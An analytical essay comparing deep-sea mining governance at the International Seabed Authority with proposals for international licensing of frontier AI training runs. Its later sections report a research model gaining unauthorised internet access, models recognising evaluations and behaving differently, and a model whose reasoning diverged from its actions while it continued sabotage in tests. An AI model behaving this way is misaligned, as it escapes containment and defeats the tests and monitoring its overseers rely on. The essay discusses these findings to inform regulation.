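Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose that an international body deal only with states. Their twelve authors included two Microsoft employees. They would set up an International AI Organization to certify "jurisdictions", meaning states and their systems of regulation, but not companies or individual AI projects. The scheme would work as follows:

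1. States agree on minimum standards for regulating frontier AI.
2. Each state writes them into its own law and appoints a regulator, which licenses and monitors developers.
3. The organisation checks whether the state's laws and enforcement meet the standards, and certifies the state if they do.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified states, and may also refuse to sell them specialised chips.
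5. After a transition period, a state must have those trade bans in its own law to remain certified.

The last step gives governments a reason to enforce the bans, because a government that failed to do so would risk losing its own certificate. Governments often hesitate to impose sanctions because each hopes that others will bear the burden. Trager and colleagues borrow from the bodies that govern aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

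| | The Authority | Jurisdictional certification |
|---|---|---|
| **What the international body approves** | Each company's plan of work | Each state's system of regulation |
| **Check on the state** | A signed certificate of sponsorship | A review of its laws and enforcement |
| **Who licenses the company** | The Authority | The national regulator |
| **Who sees confidential plans** | The Secretariat and the Commission | The national regulator |
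| **What a lax state risks** | Liability, if its failure causes damage | Trade in AI products, and perhaps access to chips |

Certification would address a weakness in the seabed system. The Authority can sign a contract before the sponsor has a mining law or anyone to enforce it, and a lax sponsor may face no consequences unless something goes badly wrong. Under certification, a state would have to show that it could regulate its developers before they benefited. Keeping technical secrets with national regulators would also make the scheme easier for the United States or China to accept. The organisation could monitor companies itself as a service to states that, like Nauru, lack specialists.

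The scheme is weaker than the Authority at reviewing individual projects. No international official would judge a particular training run, so other countries would have to trust the regulator of the state that stood to gain most from it. The sanction is also blunt. If the American regulator licensed one reckless run, the other members would have to restrict trade with the whole United States or tolerate the run, and they would probably tolerate it. They could more easily cut off a small country, but a small country is unlikely to have a frontier developer. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a run that failed the standards into a military programme.

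Trager and colleagues wanted states to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety in November 2023, but governments have not created any similar organisation.

Combining the two systems would work better than either alone. A state would need a certificate before it could sponsor developers, and its regulator would license them and oversee most of their work. The largest or most novel runs would also need approval from the international body, which could refuse one developer without punishing a whole country. This would keep both of the seabed contractor's obligations and add the check on sponsors that the seabed system lacks. States with frontier developers would resist the international approval, and might accept it only if very few runs needed it.

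### Who would sponsor an AI developer

A hypothetical developer has managers and researchers in California, trains a model in the United Arab Emirates, raises money in Japan and Saudi Arabia, and applies for the licence through a subsidiary registered in Malta. If the place of registration determined sponsorship, Malta would be the sponsor. Malta could fine or dissolve the subsidiary, but it might own nothing except the licence.

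| State | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the applicant is registered | Fine or dissolve the company | The company may be a shell |
| Where managers and researchers work | Question staff, search offices and order managers to stop | The chips may be out of reach |
| Where the data centre stands | Inspect the chips and cut their power | It may not understand the model or know of copies elsewhere |
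| Where the investors are | Restrict funding | It would usually act too slowly to stop a run |

The United States and the United Arab Emirates should both have to sponsor this run, because together they could exercise jurisdiction over the people, records and machines involved. If the run used data centres in several countries, each host country should be a sponsor. One state could lead the review to avoid subjecting the developer to contradictory reviews, but every sponsor should be able to order the run stopped.

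Japan and Saudi Arabia should not become sponsors just because their citizens own shares. The licensing body could use a factual test like the one being developed for the seabed, asking who can start or stop the run, who can copy the model weights and who can withdraw the computing power. An investor that also supplied the chips might have more control than one with a larger shareholding. The developer would have to report changes in any of these arrangements. The parent company should also sign the licence so that it could not leave the liability with a shell company.

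If registration were the only test, a developer could shop for a lenient sponsor about as easily as a seabed company can. A contractor sponsored by Nauru can keep its engineers, ships and investors elsewhere. But a frontier developer needs a site with a great deal of electricity and thousands of controlled chips, which makes a purely nominal sponsor easier to rule out. Requiring sponsorship by the host state would exclude Malta in the example, unless the data centre were there.

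State sponsorship would not prevent a developer from choosing a permissive country for its next data centre. Moving an existing site is expensive, but computing capacity is growing so fast that developers are constantly choosing where to build new ones. Countries that want the investment may promise light regulation. Chip exporters could refuse to supply them, and other members could exclude the resulting models from their markets, but both would have to maintain these restrictions even if the governments concerned were allies.

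The Chamber's rule of equal standards would be a sound basis for AI sponsorship. Every sponsoring state should have to meet the same minimum standard but be free to set stricter rules. Certification should also test whether a regulator can do its job, for instance by requiring it to stop a training run in an unannounced exercise. A poor country could meet the standard with shared inspectors, as it could for seabed mining, and would then have as good a claim to host developers as a rich one.

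Powerful states can be lenient sponsors too. A powerful government that believes it is in a race may be more reluctant to stop its own developers than a minor host with little at stake, and it is much harder to punish. The same standards would have to bind it, and this is the strongest reason to let an international body refuse a dangerous run even when every sponsoring state supports it.

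## Assessing harm before permission is given

An international body can refuse a dangerous project only if it can recognise one beforehand. This is hard on the seabed because nobody has mined nodules commercially. The Authority has to predict a mine's effects from surveys, small trials and forecasts of how disturbed sediment will spread.

### Baselines, assessments and no-mining zones

A contractor begins with a baseline study, which records what lives at a site and how conditions vary naturally before any disturbance. The contractor then prepares an environmental impact assessment, predicting what the planned work will change and proposing ways to limit and monitor the damage. Most surveying needs no assessment, but a contractor must submit one before testing a collector. An application to mine would need a much fuller assessment.

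The draft exploitation regulations leave much of the detail about these assessments to separate standards and guidelines. In March 2026, many Council members therefore wanted the regulations to bar mining until the Authority had adopted those documents too, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

Each mine site would also contain an impact reference zone, where scientists would measure the effects of mining, and a preservation reference zone, which the contractor would leave unmined for comparison.

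A regional environmental management plan covers the combined effects of several mines. The 2012 plan for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone now closes 13 areas to mining, a total of almost 2 million square kilometres, or about a third of the region. In July 2026 the Council urged the Commission to finish similar plans for the north-west Pacific and the Indian Ocean.

No-mining zones would protect species even if every contractor's assessment were too optimistic, but only if the species in the mined areas also live in the zones. A researcher quoted by the National Oceanography Centre (2025) said that scientists mostly have no idea what lives there.

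### Harmful effects and serious harm

The Convention requires effective protection of the marine environment from "harmful effects", but two of the Council's strongest powers apply only to "serious harm". The Council can issue emergency orders to prevent serious harm, and can close an area to mining if there is substantial evidence of a risk of it. The exploration regulations define serious harm as a significant adverse change in the marine environment, which leaves the Authority to decide what counts as significant.

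In March 2025 the Council agreed that the exploitation regulations should refer to preventing "harmful effects" rather than "serious harm", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. This standard is stricter because a mine can do considerable damage before the harm is serious. It cannot rule out all damage, since a collector removes the nodules that some animals live on. The Authority still has to decide how much damage, over what area and for how long, is compatible with effective protection.

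The rules could sensibly use both "harmful effects" and "serious harm". A contractor would have to change its methods if harmful effects exceeded an agreed limit, and stop work if there were evidence of serious harm.

### The 2022 collector trial

The best evidence about the effects of a modern collector comes from a trial in NORI's contract area. NORI submitted an environmental impact statement in 2021. The Commission reviewed it, asked for more information and cleared the trial in September 2022, between its regular meetings. The Council did not vote, because the trial fell under NORI's existing exploration contract.

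In October 2022 NORI and the engineering company Allseas drove a prototype collector along about 80 kilometres of seabed at a depth of 4,280 metres. The machine worked inside a 2-by-4-kilometre test field and sent more than 3,000 tonnes of nodules up a pipe.

Stewart, Wiklund and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of an industrial deep-sea mining trial on macrofaunal biodiversity*, counted the small animals in the sediment before and after the trial. These were mostly worms, crustaceans and molluscs between 0.3 millimetres and 2 centimetres long. Each sample was a box of mud covering a quarter of a square metre. The team collected samples on three expeditions in the two years before the trial and on one expedition two months after it, in the test area and at control sites that the collector did not touch. Comparing the changes in the two places allowed them to separate the collector's effect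 from natural variation.

The 80 samples contained 4,350 animals, and the team sorted 3,826 of them into 788 species. The main analysis used 67 samples from the test area and two control sites. The tracks and the plume site share the same earlier figures in the table because both were in or near the test area.

| | Animals per m², November 2020 | September 2022 | December 2022, after the trial | Species per sample, before and after | Species expected in 100 animals, before and after |
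|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector tracks | 332 | 168 | 106 | 32.5, then 22.2 | 79.5, then 80.5 |
| Plume site | 332 | 168 | 178 | 32.5, then 32.6 | 79.5, then 73.6 |
| Near control site | 313 | 215 | 234 | 34.8, then 45.2 | 75.9, then 81.6 |
| Far control site | 222 | 170 | 225 | 35.0, then 42.8 | 77.0, then 80.7 |

In the collector's tracks, the density of animals fell by 37 per cent and the number of species per sample by 32 per cent. This is unsurprising, since about three-quarters of the animals lived in the top 2 centimetres of sediment, which the collector disturbs. The true effect may be larger, because density rose at both control sites over the same months, by about 19 per cent on average. If density in the tracks would otherwise have risen as much, the collector reduced it by nearly half. However, neither rise at the control sites was statistically significant.

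Any 100 animals from the tracks included about as many species as before, so the collector seems to have removed animals indiscriminately, without wiping out particular groups.

Sediment stirred up by the collector settled at the plume site, 400 metres from the tracks. The number of animals there did not fall, but a few common species made up more of the community. This is weaker evidence of harm. The expected number of species in a sample of 100 animals fell by about six, and the two estimates being compared each have a standard error of about three.

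The study has several limits:

- It covers only the first two months, so it cannot show whether the animals recover or continue to decline.
- Nobody had published a measurement of how much sediment fell at the plume site, and the team sampled the plume at only one distance.
- Animals attached to nodules will be the subject of a separate paper, although they lose their habitat entirely.
- The team estimates that NORI's area contains between 1,148 and 1,391 species of this size, so hundreds remain unrecorded.

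The trial was also tiny compared with a mine. Stewart and colleagues cite a figure of 8,500 square kilometres for a commercial operation, about a thousand times the size of the test field. Animals from undisturbed mud can reach a narrow track fairly easily, but may take far longer to recolonise the middle of a large mine.

Older tests give some idea of mining's long-term effects. *Biological responses to disturbance from simulated deep-sea polymetallic nodule mining* (Jones, Kaiser and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 11 test disturbances, including seven Pacific sites that scientists had revisited for up to 26 years. Mobile animals and the smallest sediment animals often began to recover within a year, but very few groups had returned to normal after two decades. *Long-term impact and biological recovery in a deep-sea mining track* (2025) concluded that communities in directly disturbed areas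 would remain altered despite some recolonisation.

### Turning harm into numbers

The trial also shows how hard it is to set a numerical threshold for harm. Suppose the density of animals near a mine were not allowed to fall more than 25 per cent below its original baseline. The test area would have exceeded this limit before the collector arrived, because density there fell by 49 per cent between November 2020 and September 2022. The most likely cause was a change in the food supply, perhaps linked to the El Niño climate cycle.

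Measuring harm against control sites would solve this problem but would require many samples. The five samples from the plume site varied so much that the 95 per cent margin of error on their average is about half the average, so a 25 per cent fall could easily have gone unnoticed. With ten samples that varied as much, the margin would still be nearly 30 per cent of the average. Stewart and colleagues recommend at least five samples, and ideally ten, for each site and visit. *Industrial mining trial for polymetallic nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone* (Lefaible, Macheriotou and colleagues, 2024) studied a different collector and also found that natural variation made the damage hard to quantify.

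Physical thresholds are easier to enforce because instruments can measure cloudy water or noise continuously. In July 2026 Ireland told the Council it supported focusing on toxicity, turbidity, noise and light, and also wanted thresholds for biodiversity and habitat loss. The African Group, which negotiates for the Authority's African members, wanted a mandatory response whenever a threshold was crossed, which could include suspending the work. Brazil worried that there was too little science to define some thresholds.

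Brazil's concern is justified. A sensor can show that a plume has doubled the amount of sediment in the water, but a regulator also needs to know how much sediment the animals can tolerate. Most of these animals belong to species that scientists have not described.

### Evidence from the contractor

The central weakness of this system is that contractors produce most of the evidence the Authority uses to judge them. They hire the ship, decide where to take samples and write the impact assessment.

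The Commission's chair, Sissel Eriksen, told the Council in July 2026 that some contractors had done excellent scientific studies, but that many needed to explain better how their work would support future impact assessments and baselines, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The Philippines raised the same concern. The Deep Ocean Stewardship Initiative, a network of specialists, added that contractors differed in how intensively they sampled, which could leave large gaps in the baseline data. The Commission also asked for more technical and administrative support, so it may struggle to check what contractors submit.

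A study funded by a contractor can still be useful. The Metals Company, NORI's parent, paid for the 2022 research, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Deep-Sea Mining Test in the Pacific Drastically Reduced Biodiversity and Animal Populations*, and the scientists still reported substantial damage. They worked for museums, universities and research institutes and published in a scientific journal. Developers on land usually pay for their own impact assessments too, and few public bodies can afford two years of expeditions to the middle of the Pacific.

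A contractor that funds the research can influence the evidence without falsifying anything. It can choose a convenient site, stop monitoring early or avoid awkward questions. Common sampling standards would help, as would letting the Authority choose the scientists while the contractor pays them. Good evidence also takes time. The study of the 2022 trial appeared more than three years after the collector stopped, and a regulator that waited for evidence of this quality at every stage would move very slowly.

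### Best available or sufficient science

Delegates often say that the Authority should rely on the "best available" science. A regulator can meet this standard with very little evidence if nobody has anything better. States that want a stricter test ask whether the science is *sufficient* to show that mining would be acceptable. In March 2026 some delegations wanted the regulations to include a paragraph allowing exploitation only where scientific evidence showed that it could go ahead with effective protection from harmful effects. Others replied that the paragraph was redundant, because the Convention already required such protection, or that it belonged in a separate Council decision.

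Berman, Owley and Broad (2026), in *Using International Law to Protect Marine Biodiversity from Deep-Sea Mining*, make the legal case for a moratorium, arguing that international law prohibits deep-sea mining unless science shows that biodiversity and ocean health can be adequately protected, which it cannot yet do. Nodules take millions of years to form, and some animals may live only in a small area. Nobody knows how far the damage might spread to other ecosystems, or whether it might affect food supplies and the climate. Supporters of mining say it would supply metals for renewable energy with less harm than mines on land, but Berman and colleagues cite critics who expect seabed mining to add to land mining rather than replace it.

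The alternative is to learn in stages. A contractor would run a small test, then a larger pilot, and begin full production only if the results stayed within agreed limits. The strongest argument for this approach is that surveys of an undisturbed seabed cannot show what a collector does to it. The 2022 trial provided that information while disturbing part of an 8-square-kilometre field in a region of 6 million square kilometres.

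The main disagreement is over whether the steps are reversible. Removing nodules is permanent, so the most a regulator can do is stop the damage from spreading. That becomes harder once a contractor has secure rights and has spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Some effects may take decades to appear, and by then the contractor could have moved on to the next step.

The case for small steps therefore seems convincing for tests but weak for commercial mining. States could allow well-designed trials during a moratorium, and should say in advance which findings would end it. Otherwise, opponents of mining could always call the science insufficient, and supporters could call it sufficient whenever metal prices rose.

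### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

An AI licensing body would have even less to examine at the application stage. Scientists can survey a nodule field before anyone mines it, but a new model does not exist until the developer has trained it. Developers can predict fairly well how far a model's average error will fall with more compute, but they are much worse at predicting particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks.

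Important evidence can arrive late, as it did with OpenAI's model Astra. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more tests, *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new security flaws on its own and work out how to use them against many well-defended systems.

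Like a limit on sediment in the water, this threshold is defined by a dangerous result rather than by the size of the project. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. A licensing body could use similar thresholds as stopping points in a developer's plan of work, but it would still have to base its initial decision on forecasts.

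Training runs also pose a different kind of risk from mines. A mine is certain to do some harm, and the dispute is over how much. Most training runs will probably do little direct harm, but one might produce a model capable of a catastrophe. A regulator would therefore learn less about the next run from ten harmless ones than it would about the next mine from ten well-studied ones. "Harmful effects" would be too broad a reason to refuse a training licence, since almost any useful model can do some harm. A licensing body should look for a serious risk and, unlike the Council when it closes an area, should not wait for substantial evidence of one.

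### Safety cases

OpenAI has begun to adopt the safety case, the kind of structured argument that Belfield wanted regulators to demand. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear engineers do not face.

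By November OpenAI had a more definite system. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. During research, the main safeguard is containing the model. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

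These stages resemble the seabed sequence of test, pilot and mine. Learning in steps suits AI better in one respect, because a developer can save a copy of a half-trained model, test it thousands of times and delete it if the results are bad, while nobody can restore a patch of seabed. This advantage disappears if the model escapes or someone steals its weights. A licensing body should therefore examine containment at least as carefully as the forecast of what the model will do. Good containment, like a no-mining zone, still offers some protection when the forecast is wrong.

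Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates what assessors would have to judge. One of its main claims is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (a tendency to act against their developer's intentions) that the company has not discovered. The report supports this claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training methods and direct tests. It rates the individual arguments more cautiously than the overall claim, using terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely".

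Several moderately good arguments can justify a strong conclusion only if they do not all depend on the same assumption. If models had learned to behave well in tests, both the direct tests and Anthropic's experience with earlier models would be less reliable. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its analysis, along with the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly as models grow.

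### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a sediment plume, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

It is already common for AI models to suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. In separate work, the institute found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish the institute's test scenarios from real use when asked to.

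A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily change its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's review connected this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But the company gave little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Assessors need to know both to decide how far to discount a good result.

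Reading a model's written reasoning can help assess harm, but the reasoning does not always match what the model does. When the AI Security Institute tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview's reasoning diverged from its actions in 65 per cent of the cases where it continued the sabotage, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two other Claude models.

Tests can also miss problems for more ordinary reasons. In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had missed severe misalignment found later, and it added tests for the behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that control should depend mainly on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This is good advice for released models, but a licensing body would also have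 to apply it to models that only the developer's staff use.

A licensing body should give bad test results more weight than good ones. If a model helps with a biological weapon in a test, that shows it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. A refusal is much weaker evidence, because the model may have refused only because it recognised the test. Assessors could make tests more realistic by basing them on records of ordinary use, and could check whether the model's behaviour changes when they strengthen or weaken the signs of a test.

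Assessors would also need independence from the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes bringing in four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to evaluate the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessment protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This improves on relying only on a developer's own evidence, though the assessors still work there at the company's invitation. A licensing body should choose the assessors itself, pay them from application fees and make their access a condition of the licence.

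## The unfinished mining code and the two-year rule

Many of the seabed standards described so far, including the parent company's liability and the ban on "harmful effects" from mining, exist only in a draft. The parts of the Authority's mining code that cover prospecting and exploration are in force. The Authority adopted exploration rules for nodules in July 2000, sulphides in May 2010 and crusts in July 2012, and has been working on exploitation rules since 2014.

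### Contracts first, mining rules later

The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (Centre for International Law, 1994) requires the Authority to follow an "evolutionary approach", adopting rules as activities progress and taking account of the long delay in commercial mining. This was sensible in 1994, because detailed rules for machines that nobody had built would probably have been wrong.

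The gap between the two sets of rules has now lasted more than 25 years. Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources signed its nodule contract on 19 July 2006, according to the International Seabed Authority's *BGR (PMN) At-Sea Training Programme 2027* (2026). The Council extended that contract in July 2026, almost exactly 20 years later. The International Seabed Authority (2026) also lists the French research institute Ifremer and Japan's Deep Ocean Resources Development Company among the six contractors that received extensions in March. When those extensions end, the two organisations will have been exploring for about 30 years.

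Each contractor has priority to mine its site, so by issuing contracts early, the Authority promised many companies and governments a place in the industry before it decided how mining would have to be done, or whether it would be acceptable at all. Those contractors and their sponsors now have a strong interest in seeing the rules finished.

### The drafts

According to Roland Holst's *Exploiting the deep seabed for the benefit of humankind* (2023), the Authority set itself a deadline of 2020 to finish the mining code and issued draft regulations in March 2019. When it became clear that the Council would miss the deadline, members said that getting the rules right mattered more than finishing on time.

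| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Work on the exploitation rules begins |
| March 2019 | The Authority issues draft regulations |
| 2020 | The Authority misses its own deadline |
| June 2021 | Nauru invokes the two-year rule |
| July 2023 | The two years run out, and the Council aims for 2025 |
| March to July 2024 | First reading of a single consolidated text |
| March to July 2025 | Second reading, with regulations 1–55 in March and 56–107 in July |
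| March 2026 | The Council works through a list of outstanding issues |
| July 2026 | The Council discusses a third revision and orders a new roadmap |

The Council had no single text to negotiate until 2024. Separate working groups dealt with finance, the environment, inspection and institutional matters, and the Council planned to combine their drafts in late 2023. In March 2024 the Council covered about a third of the combined text in two weeks, and each full reading took both of the Council's sessions for the year. After the second reading, IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep-sea Mining Code* described the text as still "heavily bracketed", with square brackets marking wording that negotiators had not agreed on.

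### How the two-year rule works

Paragraph 15 in section 1 of the 1994 Agreement's annex lets one state put the whole Council on a deadline:

1. A state whose national intends to apply for a mining contract asks the Council to adopt the necessary rules.
2. The Council must complete them within two years of the request.
3. If it fails to, and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan of work.
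4. It judges the plan by the Convention, the Agreement, any rules it has adopted provisionally, and the principle that it must not discriminate among contractors.

The two-year rule protects investors if the Council never finishes the mining code. Without it, opponents of mining could delay the industry indefinitely by continuing to negotiate.

Nauru's president invoked the rule in a letter of 25 June 2021, on behalf of NORI, and the request took effect on 9 July. The African Group replied within days that the request was "likely to weaken rather than facilitate the development of an effective regime". Spain's delegation later compared the deadline to the sword of Damocles. Some critics accused Nauru of bad faith or abusing its rights. Roland Holst considers this little more than shooting the messenger, and is more troubled that a single sponsoring state, passing on the priorities of one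 company, could put such pressure on an organisation that acts for all humankind. That seems right, because the weakness lies in the treaty, which plainly gave Nauru the power it used.

The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 with no rules adopted and no application submitted, as the International Seabed Authority's *ISA Council closes Part II of its 28th session* confirms. Twelve days later, the Council of the International Seabed Authority took two decisions. The first was that if an application arrived, the Council would return to the meaning of paragraph 15 at its next meeting, before the Legal and Technical Commission finished reviewing the plan. The Secretary-General would have three business days to tell members about the application. The second was to aim to adopt the rules during the 30th session, in 2025 (International Seabed Authority, 2023). The news report *Nations aim to ink deep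 sea mining rules by 2025* (2023) called this a two-year roadmap. The Council had in effect replaced a binding two-year deadline with a voluntary one, which it also missed.

Both decisions add that commercial mining "should not be carried out" without rules, and the Council has repeated this since, most recently in July 2026. This policy statement is important, but the Council cannot amend the treaty, and paragraph 15 describes a situation in which a mine might go ahead without finished rules.

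### "Consider and provisionally approve"

Read literally, "shall" applies to both verbs, so the Council must approve any pending plan once the two years are over. The deadline would then be a real threat, which is presumably why the negotiators included it.

The Council of the International Seabed Authority has adopted a different reading. In March 2023 it said it understood that it must consider a plan but "has the capacity to decide whether or not to provisionally approve it". This reading seems more convincing, because considering an application would be pointless if the Council always had to approve it. Under paragraph 15, the Council must also base its approval on the Convention, which requires effective protection of the marine environment, and a plan that failed to provide that protection could hardly qualify. However, this reading takes away much of the clause's force.

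The same decision listed questions on which members still disagreed:

- May the Council postpone considering an application, or postpone approving it, and in what circumstances?
- Must the Commission review the plan first?
- What criteria or instructions may the Council give the Commission?
- What happens between provisional approval and the signing of a contract?

The question about the Commission could decide the outcome. If the Commission recommended a plan, two friendly states could stop the Council from rejecting it under the usual voting rule. The Council therefore emphasised that the Commission is not obliged to recommend either approval or refusal. Without a recommendation, governments would decide for themselves.

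The last question matters most to investors, because a provisional approval that might lapse when the rules arrived would be poor security for a loan. That risk may partly explain why nobody applied in 2023. If a company did apply and the Council refused, judges might eventually decide what the clause means.

### The negotiations in 2026

The Council began the year with a list of 32 outstanding issues and discussed 29 of them in March, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations*. It agreed to remove some from the list, including environmental management and monitoring. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded that members still disagreed even about which minerals the regulations should cover. Some wanted rules only for nodules, and others wanted one set for all minerals, with separate standards to handle the differences. Members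 had also not resolved confidentiality, the rights of coastal states, the treatment of shipwrecks and other underwater heritage, or the definitions of words such as "incident". The draft referred to many standards, but only a few of them existed.

In July delegates made progress on test mining, regional plans and monopolies, but they disagreed about how much work was left. The United Kingdom wanted to add liability and public consultation to the list of unresolved issues. The Pew Charitable Trusts complained that the list treated some unsettled questions as closed. Monaco said that the regulations were not ready for adoption. China warned against indefinitely expanding the set of standards that must exist before companies can apply. Spain and Russia wanted the Authority to set up its Economic Planning Commission before it considered any mine. The commission would study the effects of seabed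 mining on countries that mine the same metals on land, but the Council could not agree on how to elect its members.

On 24 July, after closed negotiations, the Council agreed on how to continue. Its decision (International Seabed Authority, 2026) required the Secretariat to share a draft roadmap by 31 October and gave members until 31 December to comment. A new negotiating text is due at least six weeks before the next session, which opens on 8 March 2027. Members will also look for ways to avoid reading the regulations line by line. The roadmap is supposed to contain milestones for "timely adoption", but the decision sets no adoption date. Malawi preferred having no date and wanted the schedule to depend on finishing the substantive discussions. Nauru complained that there was still no clear deadline five years after its request.

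A week later the number of countries supporting a moratorium or precautionary pause reached 46. Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of the Congo announced their support at the Assembly, and Malawi, Madagascar and Romania had joined shortly before. The 46 make up about 27 per cent of the Authority's members, and a moratorium would need about 115 votes in the Assembly if every member voted. Nauru argues that a moratorium has no basis in the Convention and that precaution cannot justify an indefinite ban.

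The rules had still not been adopted in October, according to Mathlouthi. In November, MiningMX's *Deep-sea mining sparks fierce global debate ahead of COP31* (2026) reported that countries were pressing for a ban before that month's UN climate summit.

### Why the rules are late

The Council must adopt mining rules by consensus, meaning that no member formally objects. The 1994 Agreement lets the Council vote on most questions if it cannot reach consensus, but keeps the Convention's exceptions, which include these rules. If a member intends to object, the Council's president convenes a conciliation committee of up to nine members, which has 14 days to look for an acceptable text. If the committee fails, the Council still cannot put the rules to a vote. One member can therefore block the rules for mining, even though 34 members may be unable to block a mine that the Commission has recommended.

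The negotiators have also adopted the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". This encourages compromise, because a state can give way on inspections and still hold out for a better deal on royalties. But one unresolved subject can hold up all the others. The Council has never put a complete text up for adoption, so no state has used its formal veto, but each state's ability to use it has been enough to keep the talks going.

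Weak demand explains well why the mining code made little progress in the early years. Until the 2010s hardly any contractor was close to mining, so the Council had little reason to spend its short sessions on the code. Weak demand does not explain the delay since 2021, when one company was ready enough to ask its sponsoring state to trigger the two-year deadline.

Gaps in the science better explain the recent delay. The Center for Biological Diversity says much of the debate has been about whether anyone knows enough to write a code. *Beyond the Mining Code* (Hong, 2026) notes that knowledge of conditions before mining is uneven across the Area, and that the combined effects of several mines are hard to assess. These gaps make it difficult to set limits on harm, but they have little bearing on confidentiality, the definition of a contractor, or disputes over how to divide the money.

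Contractors have slowed their exploration and, as the Commission's chair reported, blame the missing rules. If they are right, the delay prolongs itself, because contractors collect much of the data that the Council says it needs. But a company that has trouble raising money, or doubts that mining nodules will ever be profitable, also has a reason to blame the regulator.

Some states would prefer that mining not begin, and under consensus they can get their way without winning any argument. It is hard to tell how much of the delay they have caused. Several of them take part seriously in the drafting, and France and Germany support a pause although their own research institutes hold exploration contracts. A state that hopes mining never happens can still reasonably want strict rules in case it does.

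The Council's short calendar has contributed more to the delay than is usually acknowledged. The Council met for only 19 working days in 2026, and it also had to cover budgets, elections and contract extensions in that time. Costa Rica pointed out that a third session each year would strain small delegations. At that pace, 36 governments would need years to agree on more than a hundred regulations, even if no one opposed mining. The consensus rule is probably the main reason this slow process now has no visible end.

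### Failure or restraint

Japan told the Assembly that the Convention clearly requires the regulations to be completed. China said that agreeing on them was the most effective response to countries acting alone, and Uganda said the rules were meant to enable mining rather than defer it indefinitely. The United States, as an observer, warned that a framework that lags behind events can itself create instability. On this view, the Authority has taken fees and promises from contractors for 25 years without delivering the regulations they were waiting for, and some have begun to look for permission elsewhere.

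Others see the same record as a success. The president of Palau told the Assembly that a precautionary pause "is not an absence of leadership". Commercial mining has not begun in the Area, so it has caused no large-scale damage there. The delay has also produced useful knowledge. If the Council had met the 2023 deadline, it would have written its rules more than two years before Stewart and colleagues published results from the 2022 collector trial.

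The disagreement is partly about whether the Convention assumes that mining will happen. Michael Lodge, a former Secretary-General of the Authority, argued that the international community had settled that question long ago. Roland Holst calls this a "false necessity". The Authority must organise mining, protect the environment and share benefits fairly. In Roland Holst's view, no single understanding of the public interest takes precedence, so mining cannot be necessary for humankind to benefit. States also had poor information about the riches and the risks when they agreed to the original bargain.

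Roland Holst is right that the idea of common heritage doesn't require mining to start by any particular date. But the Convention does require the Authority to produce rules, and paragraph 15 gives states a right to ask for them. A formal pause, with stated conditions for ending it, would put states that want no mining in a stronger position than the unfinished code and unclear clause they have now. The present restraint also depends on every company capable of mining continuing to wait for the Authority's permission, which was easy when hardly anyone could mine.

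### Two years in AI

The nodules will still be there when the Council finishes the mining code, but AI developers will keep advancing while a regulator writes its rules. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. At that rate, the computing power sold per quarter would grow by a factor of 2^(24/9), or about 6.3, over the two years the rule allows.

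| Interval at the Authority | Length | Growth in quarterly chip sales at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| The two-year rule | 2 years | 6.3-fold |
| From Nauru's request to the July 2026 session | 5 years | About 100-fold |
| From the start of drafting to the end of 2026 | About 12 years | About 65,000-fold |

The last figure shows that AI rules negotiated at the Authority's pace could not be expected to fit the industry by the time they were finished. It is not a forecast, since developers would run out of money or electricity long before then.

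Even two years would be a long time. If the total stock of chips grew as fast as sales, about 84 per cent of all the computing power sold by the end of the negotiations would have been sold during them. A requirement for built-in meters that applied only to chips sold after the treaty took effect would cover none of it. A developer could also complete seven of the 104-day runs described earlier, one after another. On the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, the cost of matching a given model would fall about tenfold, so many more developers could afford it.

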